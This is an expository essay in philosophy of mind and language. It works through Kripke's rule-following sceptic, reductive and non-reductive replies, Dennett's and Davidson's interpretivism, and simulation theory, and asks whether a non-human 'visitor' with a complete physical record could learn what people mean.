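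Chisholm's main opponents were behaviourists, who hoped to replace talk of belief with talk of what people tend to do. Suppose a behaviourist says that the man in the bakery believes it is raining if he tends to open his umbrella. This works only if the man wants to stay dry, since someone who enjoys getting wet might have the same belief and leave his umbrella shut. The behaviourist can add that the man wants to stay dry, but "wants" is an intentional word too. If the behaviourist then explains wanting by what the man tends to do, he will have to mention what the man believes.

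Quine agreed in *Word and Object* (1960) that we cannot explain intentional words in other terms. He saw that one could conclude either that intentional talk is indispensable and needs its own science, or that it is baseless and such a science would be empty. He chose the second conclusion. He accepted talk of beliefs in everyday life but left beliefs out of his account of what the world ultimately contains. Non-reductionists accept the same thesis but reject the demand for a reduction. On their view, it is a plain fact that the woman in the bakery meant that it was raining, even if we can't state this fact in the vocabulary of physics.

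Both conclusions depend on the thesis. A few failed paraphrases are weak support for it, because someone might still find one that works. Kripke's puzzle about "plus" offers a more general reason to expect such paraphrases to fail.

### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's sceptic suggests that a woman who answers "125" to "68 + 57" used to mean quus by "plus", and so ought now to answer "5". He asks which fact about her shows that he is wrong. He lets her consult a perfect memory of everything she has ever done and everything that has ever gone through her mind. He concludes that if she still can't find such a fact, there isn't one.

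According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept that any fact offered in answer to the sceptic must single out the right function, making 125 the correct answer to "68 + 57" and fixing the correct answer for every other pair of numbers. Kripke also requires the fact to show why the speaker is justified in answering "125", and philosophers disagree about what this involves.

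Her past use of the word does not help, because she had never added a number as large as 57, where quus begins to differ from addition. More practice would not help either. If she had added numbers up to a million, the sceptic could redefine quus to differ only above a million.

She may protest that she learnt addition as a rule rather than a list of answers. The rule was to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. But she has applied "count" to only a limited number of heaps, and Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it normally, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further rule she gives for "count" will contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.

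A mental image wouldn't show that she means plus rather than quus. If she pictures two heaps sliding together whenever she hears "plus", someone who meant quus could have the same picture. Even if she pictures exactly 68 marbles joining exactly 57, the picture doesn't settle whether she should count them all or say "5". A special feeling that accompanied the word would help even less, since a feeling doesn't single out any number.

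Her dispositions are a better candidate. Before anyone asked her, she was disposed to answer "125" to "68 + 57", which rules out quus as the sceptic first defined it. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can then define a new quus that differs from addition only for these numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry answers "28" to "19 + 19" and "115" to "68 + 57". If his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function and has never made a mistake. Kripke's main complaint is that a disposition concerns only what someone will say. If the woman means addition, she ought to say "125", even when she is too tired to get it right.

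The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by anything. Kripke himself calls this conclusion incredible and self-defeating. He offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a "sceptical solution" that gives up the search for such a fact but keeps our practice of saying what people mean. We say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with ours often enough. This practice is useful because it helps us identify, for example, which grocers we can rely on when we want to buy five apples.

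The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues that this kind of solution is unstable. If someone says that all statements about meaning are false but that we should keep making the useful ones, they are recommending a rule for when to make such statements, even though on their own view nobody follows rules. If they say instead that these statements serve some purpose other than stating facts, there must still be correct and incorrect ways to use them for that purpose, and the sceptic can ask what makes a use correct.

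Boghossian's argument also counts against Quine's choice, since a scientist who leaves meaning out of her account of the world still intends the account to be true. Quine might reply that a scientific description of her needs to include only her disposition to assent to the account, but people are disposed to assent to false theories as well as true ones.

### The best reductive reply

Several philosophers have defended dispositional accounts of meaning against Kripke. Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary physical dispositions also cover cases that could never arise. We are willing to say that a fragile glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. He suggests that a person's disposition to give sums may also extend to numbers they will not live long enough to read.

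Boghossian replies that we can imagine the glass far away without changing anything about the glass. But to imagine the woman adding such enormous numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe, and we can't learn anything about her current dispositions from what she would do with that brain. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen with a brain like that, but this doesn't make her a potential world chess champion.

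In 2020, Jared Warren tried to account for mistakes by proposing that someone means addition if, in normal situations, she is stably disposed to reply with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or fumes, is interfering with her thinking, and we can check this without knowing what she means. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of wrong answers keeps falling as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that a clear-headed woman might mean some quus-like function but give the sum every time, so some of her answers would be wrong for that function. To exclude her, Warren would have to add that in normal situations people mean addition by "plus", which is what he set out to explain.

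Warren can fairly say that this begs the question. On his theory, anyone who is clear-headed and always gives the sum means addition, so the woman in the objection could not exist. His critics need to make her believable, which is easiest with numbers too large for anyone to add, because his theory relies on her answers and she has none for those numbers.

Lewis's appeal to naturalness might fill this gap. He argued that nothing about the woman amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. She therefore intends to go on in the same way, and adding is a way of doing so, whereas quadding requires doing something different at some point. Her dispositions would rule out functions that differ from addition for small numbers, and naturalness would rule out those that differ only for enormous ones. Together, these are probably the best reply a reductionist has.

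Boghossian objects that he sees no notion of naturalness that applies both to properties in laws of nature, such as electric charge, and to functions on numbers. Crispin Wright's work suggests a different objection. The woman knows immediately that "125" fits what she means, without comparing the naturalness of functions, and we normally take her word for what she means. It would be odd if her meaning depended on something she had never considered. But a person can know that something is so without considering what makes it so. People knew when they were thirsty long before anyone knew what thirst consists in. Boghossian's objection is harder to answer, because Lewis explained naturalness through physics.

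Boghossian concludes that we cannot reduce the contents of thoughts to anything else. In 2015 he went further. Suppose the woman means addition, even though her dispositions also fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers she could never reach. Then someone could match her in every non-semantic respect and mean something different, so meaning would not even supervene on the facts in the visitor's record.

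Kripke called the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is simply a state of its own kind desperate. He thought it left the state completely mysterious, and he could not see how a finite state of a finite mind could rule out every quus-like reading. Boghossian answers that Kripke needs an argument that such states are impossible and doesn't give one. Boghossian is right, but the non-reductionist still has little to say about how the woman's state of mind covers numbers she has never thought of.

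### Explaining meaning "from outside"

Ginsborg's *Inside and Outside Language* (2011) examines the views of Barry Stroud, who thought it hopeless to explain meaning "from outside", that is, without supposing that anyone means or understands anything. Stroud agreed with Wittgenstein that a word has meaning because of how people use it, but he held that we must describe this use in terms of meaning. It is not enough to report that Wittgenstein's builder makes the sound "Slab!" and that his assistant then moves a stone. We have to say that the builder is using the sound to order a slab. Likewise, Stroud denied that we specify what "red" means by saying that people in a community apply it only to red things. We have to add that they use it to say that a thing is red.

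Child (2020), in *‘We can go no further’*, defends a milder view, which he attributes to Wittgenstein. In his example, one person has to repeat whatever rhythm another person claps. She follows the rule correctly if she claps the same rhythm, but this takes for granted what it is to clap the same rhythm. It doesn't help to say that her clapping must agree with the other person's, because agreement is no simpler than what we wanted to explain. Nor is she right just because she feels satisfied, since people often feel satisfied when they are wrong. If feelings decided the matter, we would also need experiments to discover whether 4 + 1 always makes 5. Child concludes that we can specify what accords with a rule only by expressing the rule itself. He admits that he has no proof of this, and that the case depends on finding the same fault in each new proposal.

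A sound engineer might object that we can define sameness of rhythm: the intervals between the claps must be in the same proportions, to within a few hundredths of a second. Child could reply that this only restates the rule, and that the margin depends on what the clappers will accept. But the engineer has restated it without mentioning meaning or understanding, and it isn't obvious that a reduction has to do more than that.

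Child accepts that facts about meaning depend on other facts. Wittgenstein imagines one chimpanzee scratching a simple figure in the earth and another then scratching a row of the same figures. If this happens only once, nobody has given or followed a rule. If we also see the first chimpanzee showing the second what to do, and see imitation, failed attempts, rewards and punishments, we will probably say that one is writing down rules and the other is following them. The example shows part of what rule-following involves, but calling an attempt a failure already presupposes a standard of correctness.

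Child (2019), in *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience*, also holds that what people mean supervenes on non-semantic facts about how they use their words, including what they are disposed to do. Suppose two people look at the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and each says "Now I can go on!" Both then hesitate and write nothing. One had understood the series, in which the gaps grow by two each time, but then lost track of it, while the other had never understood it. Their actual behaviour is the same, but when they spoke, only the one who understood was disposed to write 41, 55, 71.

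Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor deny that meaning supervenes on use. They think there could be ghosts with beliefs and desires but no other interesting properties, so two worlds could be alike in every non-semantic respect but differ in what their ghosts think. Child replies that supposing such ghosts are possible simply assumes that supervenience is false and gives no reason to believe that it is.

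If Child is right, the visitor's record can determine what the townspeople mean, even though nobody can define meaning in the record's terms. But the record must include what people would have done as well as what they did. Child notes that Wittgenstein allowed that two people might differ in what they could do or remember without any difference in their brains. If so, even a perfect record of brain states would leave out that difference.

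Ginsborg thinks that Stroud fails to distinguish two senses of "outside". In the first sense, we explain a language from outside if we state what all its words mean without using those words or any others with the same meanings. Someone who lacked the concept of a slab could then acquire it from our explanation. Ginsborg agrees that such an explanation is impossible, because nobody could acquire a first language by reading a theory of it. In the second sense, we may use the word "slab" freely, but we may not say that anyone means or thinks something about slabs. "When he hears a shout of 'Slab' he brings a slab" is an explanation from outside in this sense only. Ginsborg argues that Stroud's reasons rule out only the first kind of explanation.

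Ginsborg uses the distinction to defend dispositions against Kripke. He wanted a description of the woman's disposition from which someone could tell which function she meant. Ginsborg thinks this makes sense only if meaning has to serve as an instruction to the speaker, an assumption Stroud rejects. Without it, we can say that the woman is disposed to give the sum, as we say that a glass is disposed to break, without listing every circumstance in which it would. This removes one of Kripke's demands, but it doesn't answer Boghossian's later point that the woman has no disposition at all when the numbers are too big for her.

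Ginsborg nevertheless doubts that dispositions are enough for meaning. She imagines an assistant with the peculiarity that the sound "Slab" causes him to fetch a slab. He may even know that it has this effect on him. He brings the right stone every time, but he doesn't understand the word. She suggests that he lacks a sense that bringing the slab is the appropriate response to the sound. To have that sense, he only has to see what he is doing as fitting what he has just heard. He need not think that he is obeying a rule or that the sound has a meaning.

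Ginsborg compares this to the way we look when someone points. We look from the wrist towards the fingertip and take that to be the way to look, without any view about what other people do. After training, we respond to an arbitrary sound such as "Slab" in the same way. On her account, someone means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum and takes each such answer to be appropriate. This is a partial reduction, because it explains all other contents through one attitude that she leaves unexplained.

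Child disagrees, holding that the idea of taking an action to be correct is no more basic than the idea of following a rule. Ginsborg's example of pointing gives her some support, since a small child seems to follow a pointing finger before she could follow a rule. But appealing to what a speaker takes to be appropriate doesn't help with mistakes, because the man who forgets to carry takes "115" to be just as appropriate as his correct answers. To say that he means addition, Ginsborg must hold that he has a disposition to give the sum and that another disposition interferes with it, as a strong electric field can stop salt from dissolving.

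Her account would still make the visitor's task smaller. The visitor could look for what people are disposed to do and for signs that they find it fitting, rather than for a separate physical mark of every belief and meaning.

### Hearing what someone says

Kripke's sceptic assumes that the woman could interpret anything she has in mind in more than one way. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, argues that Wittgenstein raised this idea to reject it. Suppose a walker comes to a signpost and wonders whether to follow the pointed end or the blunt end. Someone adds a notice that reads "Follow the point". If the walker has to interpret the post, he has to interpret the notice too, and a second notice explaining the first would also need interpreting. In §198 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

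If understanding always required an interpretation, we would have two choices. We could accept the paradox in §201, that any action can be made out both to accord with a rule and to conflict with it, so that nothing is correct or incorrect. Or we could suppose that each of us has in mind an interpretation that needs no further interpreting and determines every future step, like a machine whose parts can never bend. McDowell thinks Wittgenstein found both unacceptable. He points out that Wittgenstein goes on to say in §201 that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". Kripke takes the paradox to be Wittgenstein's own conclusion, but McDowell objects that this reading doesn't fit the rest of the section.

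The ordinary walker just follows the signpost, as he has learnt to do. McDowell argues that his training not only causes him to turn left but also introduced him to a custom, and that his turning left counts as following the sign because it belongs to that custom. If we describe the custom only as bodies moving and people feeling comfortable about it, we lose the difference between going the right way and the wrong way.

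Adding that other people approve does not recover this difference. Wittgenstein imagines a man who is ordered to fetch a yellow flower and brings one because it gave him a feeling of satisfaction after he heard the order. The person who gave the order can reply that she didn't ask for a flower that would give him that feeling. McDowell adds that she didn't ask for a flower that all the bystanders would approve of either.

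Boghossian gave a more recent version of the regress in 2012. He argued that to follow a rule, one has to infer what it requires in the present case. But inferring is also following a rule, so one would need a further inference, and so on. Alexander Miller draws on McDowell to reply that a person with the right training applies the rule without any step in between. This stops the regress but makes it harder to say how following a rule differs from a well-drilled habit. McDowell appeals to custom, but that answer works only for someone who already accepts that we can't describe customs from outside.

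McDowell concludes that people who share a language can hear what someone means in his words, without having to work it out from the noises he makes. The man in the bakery hears the woman say that it is raining. According to McDowell, she presents something different to him than to people who don't know the language, and "a capacity for a meeting of minds" holds a linguistic community together. He would therefore deny that the man is a radical interpreter who works very fast.

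Davidson agrees with more of this argument than its apparent attack on him suggests. His interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and holding a sentence true is already an intentional attitude, which Davidson never claimed to explain in physical terms. He thought that when we attribute beliefs we have to interpret the speaker as largely rational, and that physics has no counterpart to this requirement, so there can be no strict laws connecting the mental with the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies him as holding that thought and language are interdependent, with neither explaining the other. Claudine Verheggen uses his argument about triangulation against reduction. On her reading, a creature can have standards of correctness only if it is aware that it might be mistaken, and it gets this awareness by talking with someone else about things they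 both respond to. Since that conversation already involves such standards, it can't explain them in more basic terms.

Davidson can also deny that his interpreter falls into the regress. Wittgenstein's remarks in §201 concern replacing one expression of a rule with another. A T-sentence does more, because it uses a sentence of the interpreter's own language to state when the speaker's sentence is true. She would face the regress only if she also had to interpret her own language and, like the man in the bakery, she does not.

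McDowell and Davidson disagree about whether a theory of truth helps explain how people who share a language understand each other. But they agree that meaning is irreducible, and Davidson nonetheless described how an interpreter could work out what a speaker of an unfamiliar language means.

### From irreducible to inaccessible

Even if the visitor's record contains only non-intentional facts, and nobody can state what people mean in non-intentional terms, it doesn't follow that she can't learn what they mean. Suppose an economist visits an island where people hand over shells and receive fish, pay fines in shells and quarrel about shells they have lent. She could not define money in physical terms, because no physical description covers shells, coins, cheques and bank balances and nothing else. She can still work out that the shells are money, because she already knows what money is. Similarly,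 if the visitor has beliefs and a language, and knows that she has them, she can look for the same things in the town without defining belief or meaning in terms of particles.

In a passage that Child discusses, Wittgenstein describes the kind of evidence the visitor could use. The men of a tribe go through a series of physical tests before a war. The examiner's orders all begin with the same expression, which might mean "Go through the test". One order continues with another expression, and when the men hear that expression in battle, they throw their boomerangs. A man also uses it when he tells his chief about the battle. These uses justify translating the examiner's order as "Go through the test for throwing the boomerang". Child stresses that the evidence does not define what the words mean, since a sound might regularly precede boomerang throwing and mean something else. It is still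 the sort of evidence an anthropologist would use, and the visitor could use it too, provided she knows what an order and a report are.

The argument therefore needs another premise, such as that the visitor has no intentional concepts at all. She could then record events and explain them in physical terms, but it is doubtful that she could be trying to interpret anyone.

One could instead add that meaning does not supervene on the facts in the visitor's record, as Boghossian came to think. But the man in the bakery has far less evidence than she does, since he only hears one sentence and glances at the sky. If he can know what the woman means although his evidence doesn't settle it, we need a reason to deny that the visitor can.

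McDowell seems to supply one. He says that what a speaker's meaning consists in is not open to just anyone, and that direct contact with it requires command of the language. This would explain why the man understands at once and the visitor doesn't. But every foreigner starts without command of the language, and many acquire it. McDowell's claim also concerns only direct contact, so she might still find out indirectly what the man simply hears. To exclude her, one would have to show that she could never learn the language and could not discover what its speakers mean in any other way.

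A 1965 essay by Stroud comes closer to showing this. He considered the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 and the people who price wood by the ground it covers, and concluded that they would be "beings which we could not understand". Ginsborg agrees that people can communicate only if they share natural reactions of this kind. If the visitor's reactions differ from ours as the pupil's do, training might never work on her. The premise would then be about agreement in judgements, and a reductionist could accept it as easily as Stroud did.

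Stroud's later work suggests a premise about particular concepts. To tell someone what "otiose" means, it isn't enough to say that people use it the same way as "functionless", because someone who knew neither word could know that. We have to say that it means functionless, which requires using a word we understand. Ginsborg accepts this point, since it rules out only the ambitious kind of explanation from outside. Stroud's point yields an argument against the visitor if we add that she lacks some concept the townspeople have and could never acquire it. She could then know that a word has a meaning, and even which other words share it, but she could not say or think what it means.

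This argument does not depend on irreducibility, because a reductionist who says that the woman is disposed to give the sum also has to know what a sum is. The visitor may still understand part of the language, since she may have some of our concepts and lack others. The visitor could hardly have mastered the physics in her record without addition. Unless quadding comes naturally to her, "plus", the word Kripke's sceptic chose as his example, should be one of the easiest for her to translate.

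## Must the interpreter think like the speaker?

Suppose the visitor knows the townspeople's words for rain and washing, and knows that the woman in the bakery has left her sheets on the line. When it rains, the baker expects the woman to hurry home, though nobody has told him she will. Philosophers disagree about how he predicts this. Theory theorists think he applies general knowledge about minds, perhaps without being aware of it. Simulationists think he uses his own mind as a model, so he considers what he would do if rain were falling on his sheets and expects the same of her. Any intelligence could in principle learn a theory, but only a mind sufficiently like the woman's could serve as a model of hers. If the simulationists are right, the visitor may fail to understand people even if she knows all the facts.

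### What the Martians miss

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses an alarm clock's parts and the laws of physics to work out when it will ring. From the design stance, one ignores the parts and assumes the clock will work as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats a thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People take this stance towards one another all the time, and it nearly always works.

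Dennett holds that to be a believer is just to be something whose behaviour one can reliably predict from the intentional stance, and that a believer believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. A lectern doesn't qualify, because attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve our predictions. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we can predict that it will stay put without attributing any beliefs to it.

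Nozick's Martians, who predict everything we do from physics, seem to threaten this account. They don't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on whether the stance is useful, people would be believers only for observers who can't predict their behavior from physics. Dennett replies that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact, even if the Martians overlook it.

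In the contest to predict what happens after Mrs. Gardner's telephone call, the human doesn't know about the junction five miles away where her husband's car will slow down and so avoid a collision. Yet the human knows that the husband will get back into the car after he stops to buy wine, and that if the first shop is shut he will probably try another. The Martian can calculate this too, but he needs a new calculation for every shut shop or flat tyre, and his calculations don't explain why so many different journeys end with the husband bringing home a bottle of wine.

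A patient Martian might notice this and start to group these journeys together. He would then be close to discovering that Mr. Gardner wants to bring home some wine. He already had the physical facts he needed, but lacked a way of classifying them. The visitor is in the same position with her record.

Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human already treats the human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He suggests that the human could learn the Martians' language, which they transmit by X-rays, and compete in disguise. The Martian would then take the intentional stance towards his opponent but not towards Mrs. Gardner.

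To take this stance towards the townspeople, the visitor needs to know what they ought to want. Dennett's list of basic human desires includes survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Citing one usually ends a series of "why?" questions. The visitor may want none of them, but she can learn the list as a beekeeper learns what bees need. So far, the intentional stance looks like a theory that anyone could use.

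But the list is far from enough to make a prediction. Dennett asks why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college award degrees whenever it liked. The full answer is long, but people produce it easily and mostly agree on the main points. It isn't obvious that they consult a theory of other people to do so. They may instead think about degrees and about what they would do if they ran a college that was short of money.

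### Two ideal interpreters

Dennett's account is a form of interpretivism, the view that what someone believes and means is exactly what a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to them. Byrne attributes interpretivism to both Dennett and Davidson, and states it for belief as follows:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute to *x* the belief that *p*.

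Interpretivists offer this as an a priori truth, one we can know without investigating any particular believers. The interpreter must not start out knowing what *x* believes, or the claim would be trivial.

Byrne thinks that Dennett and Davidson have different interpreters in mind. Dennett's, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, uses everyday methods but never gets tired or misapplies them. She has to see and hear the person she is interpreting, if only on film. Byrne compares her to someone judging whether a painting is beautiful. The judge couldn't tell from a list of the colour patches on the canvas, and would have to look at the painting or at a duplicate made from the list. Davidson's Radical Interpreter starts from bare data about which sounds a speaker makes in which circumstances, so she could work entirely from a written report.

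The visitor has no human senses, and her record is like the list of colour patches, so she cannot be a Homely Interpreter. She could build a duplicate of the bakery from her record and ask a human to watch it, but then the human would be the interpreter.

Byrne's first objection, which applies only to the Homely Interpreter, is that there could be strange believers whose beliefs she would miss. One might give off rays that confuse any observer who comes near. It won't help to ask what she would say if he gave off no rays, because some of his beliefs may produce the rays by a law of nature. Another believer might be too small to see. A third might believe, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him, and have such superb senses that he would give up this belief as soon as anyone observed him. A claim that is supposed to hold a priori has to cover even fanciful cases like these.

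The second objection is that an interpreter who knows only what you actually did can't always tell what you believed. Suppose you are walking in a forest, glimpse a rabbit in the grass and think "Lo, a rabbit", but you are busy thinking about Quine, so you show no sign of having seen it and soon forget it. You did believe there was a rabbit ahead, and if you had met a hunter a moment later, you would have told him about it. Yet you moved exactly as you would have if you hadn't noticed the rabbit. To tell whether you noticed it, the interpreter would have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, and neither ordinary people nor anthropologists know such facts beyond what they can work out from watching.

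The visitor does better here than either of Byrne's interpreters. She knows the state of your brain and the laws that govern it, so she can calculate what sounds you would have made to the hunter, though she still has to find out that those sounds are about a rabbit. The example shows that people have beliefs that everyday methods would miss, which is a problem for interpretivism but not for her.

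The third objection is about language. Suppose an idealised English speaker arrives in China. Byrne sees little hope of arguing that she must be able to learn Chinese by the methods she uses to interpret her neighbours at home. Davidson's interpreter has better methods, and Davidson argued that languages are public. Byrne grants, for the sake of argument, that it must be possible for others to know what a speaker's sentences mean. But it doesn't follow that they could have learnt this by watching him. He may hardly ever talk, so even if they could learn the language from someone, they might not be able to learn it from him. The visitor could turn to his more talkative neighbours if she had reason to think that he spoke as they did.

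In a footnote, Byrne raises the problem of anthropocentrism. The ideal interpreter is an idealised human being, so interpretivism seems to imply that no believer could speak a language that humans were unable to interpret. Nagel's nine-year-olds would draw this conclusion about our mathematicians. An interpretivist could avoid it by allowing other creatures to be ideal interpreters too, but would then have to say whose attributions counted when interpreters disagreed. If the visitor's attributions counted, her interpretation of the townspeople would be correct by definition.

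### Beliefs relative to a model

In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry (2021) defends a version of interpretivism that has no ideal interpreter. He is answering a dilemma that Krzysztof Poslajko drew from Byrne's paper. If the interpreter is ideal, she has little to do with how people actually interpret one another. If she is an ordinary person, and beliefs depend on her judgements, she can never be wrong about what anyone believes.

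Curry argues that beliefs depend on an interpreter's model of what a believer is like, not on her judgement that someone fits the model. He imagines George, who pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. In Nadia's model, someone who believes that eating meat is wrong avoids burgers even when alone and condemns factory farming sincerely. George does neither, so he lacks the belief by Nadia's own standard, although she is convinced that he has it.

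Curry's account helps with the first two of Byrne's three objections, though he does not go through them one by one. Rays that confuse an observer might affect what she thinks of a man without affecting whether he fits her model. And since these models describe what people are disposed to do, the walker who would have told the hunter about the rabbit can fit the model of someone who has seen a rabbit. The account is less help with language. To find out whether a foreigner fits her model, Nadia needs to know whether he is condemning factory farming or praising the sausages when he speaks over dinner.

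This account leads to a form of relativism, which Curry (2020) accepts in *Interpretivism and norms*. For example, a parishioner asks awkward questions about Easter but never misses mass. Her deacon thinks the faithful accept what their pastors teach them, so he says she doesn't believe in the resurrection. Her priest thinks taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, so he says she does. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Curry concludes that both may be right, each relative to his own model. He compares them to a human and a black bear who see the same raspberry as different colours, though neither misperceives it. He expects such disagreements to be unusual, because people copy, teach and correct one another until their models are much the same.

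Nobody has taught or corrected the visitor in this way, so her models of belief might differ widely from the townspeople's. On Curry's view, her attributions could still be true relative to her own models, but that would not achieve much. She wants to know what the woman believes as the woman's neighbours understand belief, so she has to learn their models. Curry thinks the priest could come to appreciate the deacon's model without adopting it, and he gives no reason why the visitor could not do the same with more effort.

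Ball, in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, argues that a correct interpretation should not depend on the interpreter's peculiarities. Bees can see ultraviolet light and we can't, but with some knowledge of optics we can still say that a bee sees an ultraviolet pattern on a flower. Our interests also affect how we apply words. We call the sea "water" but don't call a cup of tea "water", even though the sea contains far more besides H₂O than the tea does. If a lion could talk, its use of words would presumably depend on what lions care about, and a correct interpretation would have to respect the lion's interests instead of ours.

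Ball thinks that the interpreter and the speaker need to share only a sensitivity to truth. The argument, which comes from John Hawthorne, is that anyone interested in whether it is raining is also interested in whether it is true that it is raining. So all agents have an interest in truth, whatever else they care about. The visitor easily meets this requirement. But it is a condition on what makes an interpretation correct, and she could meet it without having any idea why people distinguish tea from water.

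### Whose mistakes to expect

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity takes speakers to be right as often as possible, so she will sometimes attribute to them beliefs that are true only by accident. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed replacing charity with a principle of humanity. It requires the interpreter to assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world in a way as similar as possible to her own. She should therefore attribute to him the errors that she would make in his place.

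In Grandy's example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and he isn't a philosopher. The only man who does have a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who only wanted to make Paul right would credit him with a true belief about the man in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would credit him with a false belief about the man with the water, because anyone might make that mistake and Paul has no way of knowing who is in the garden. Byrne, citing Simon Blackburn, describes the contrast roughly as maximising truth versus maximising intelligibility. Lewis's version of charity already allows for reasonable errors, so charity and humanity can be similar in practice.

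Grandy's principle of humanity is clearly better for human interpreters, but the visitor would go wrong if she followed it to the letter. She has no eyes, so the shape of a glass would never mislead her about its contents as it misled Paul, and her own typical mistakes would not help her predict his. She has to use the principle as a theory about humans, expecting the errors that they make in Paul's place. She can learn about these errors from her record, in which people misjudge glasses quite often.

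The visitor could make sense of these errors instead of treating them as brute facts. Ball quotes Deborah Tollefsen's condition that an action is intelligible to us only if "it makes sense to us that it made sense to the agent". This requires less likeness between interpreter and speaker than Grandy's condition does. Once the visitor knows that people recognise drinks partly by their glasses, she can see why Paul's conclusion made sense to him.

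### Thinking about the same things

Simulationists often say that we predict other people by running our own minds "off line", with someone else's beliefs and desires as input. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that this hardly differs from having a theory. If you could disconnect your heart, feed it the signals it would get if you had climbed three flights of stairs, and find that it beat 120 times a minute, you could predict other people's heart rates without having studied hearts. But each feature of your heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, would affect a group of your predictions, just as a separate sentence in a theory would. On the best account of unconscious knowledge that Heal knows of, you would have a theory of hearts simply because you had a heart you could test in this way.

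If running a mind off line is no more than this, the visitor can do it without being like a human herself. She could build a working model of a human mind from her record, give it a townsperson's beliefs and desires, and see what it produced.

In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, Heal (2009) distinguishes a claim about mechanisms from one about abilities, and defends the claim about abilities. She holds that when we work out what someone will conclude about a subject, we use our own ability to think about that subject. She calls thinking about the same subject matter as the other person "co-cognition". Suppose a man knows the last bus leaves at nine and sees that it is ten past. You expect him to conclude that he has missed it. If it is snowing, you may expect him to wait in case the bus is late. You make both predictions by thinking about buses, clocks and snow.

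To predict what people will conclude without thinking the subject through yourself, you would need a theory of what they conclude about buses in snow, during strikes and on public holidays, and similar theories for every other subject. Researchers have had great difficulty stating how a reasoner picks out what is relevant from everything it knows. A theory theorist has to say that ordinary people already know the answer, at least unconsciously, and learnt it as small children. Heal finds this hard to believe. She accepts that people know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thinks we have to think through particular beliefs ourselves to find out where they will lead.

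Heal compares following someone else's reasoning with thinking about what is merely possible. When you ask what would happen if it snowed, you use the same abilities that you use when you see that it is snowing. Heal argues that even if scientists found that different parts of the brain are active in the two cases, this couldn't show that you had one theory about what happens and another about what might happen, because we can make no sense of that idea. She would say the same if they found such a difference between reasoning for ourselves and following someone else's reasoning.

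This is a good explanation of how the baker understands his customer, but it excludes the visitor only from subjects she can't think about. She can think about rain, wet sheets and buses. She also doesn't have to agree with the people she is interpreting, since a person can think a thought through without accepting it. Heal also limits her claim to how ordinary people think about one another's thoughts. She has some sympathy with the stronger view that no science could remove the need to simulate, but she says she has not done enough to make it plausible.

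If the visitor did find some other way to interpret us, she might still miss something. In *Awareness of Belief*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes mindreaders, who know which actions a person's beliefs should lead to, from interpreters, who also know why the beliefs should lead to them. Someone could use a map to find her way around Bielefeld without understanding that it works because it represents the town. Similarly, someone might know that a certain belief makes Molly take an umbrella when she wants to stay dry, without seeing that taking it is sensible because of what Molly believes, namely that the umbrella will keep her dry.

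To see this, we have to think about umbrellas and rain ourselves, as Heal says we do. A visitor who relied only on a theory of what causes what in human brains might become a perfect mindreader in Butterfill's sense, but to understand Molly's reasons as reasons, she would have to follow them.

### When the speaker is too unlike us

The philosopher Stephen Stich drew a more pessimistic conclusion from how we use ourselves to describe others. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he argued that when we say someone believes that *p*, we are saying she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say *p* sincerely. On this view, when we attribute a belief to someone, we are judging how similar she is to us.

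Stich's best-known example is Mrs. T., an old woman who remembered the assassination of President McKinley from her youth. As her memory failed, she could still answer "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to him, but she could no longer say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Most people are reluctant to say she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Her state had lost most of the connections to other beliefs that our belief about McKinley has, and there was no precise moment at which it had lost too many to count as the same belief.

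If Stich is right, we can't attribute beliefs to a creature that differs too much from us. We say that a dog believes there is a bone under the tree, though it knows nothing about skeletons, because for most purposes the dog is similar enough to us. With a much stranger creature, perhaps none of our sentences would come close enough to describe what it believed. It would still have inner states that guided its behavior, and a scientist could study them, but our question about what it believed would have no answer. The visitor might be in this position with the woman in the bakery. More evidence wouldn't help, because none of the sentences available to her would come close enough to what the woman believed.

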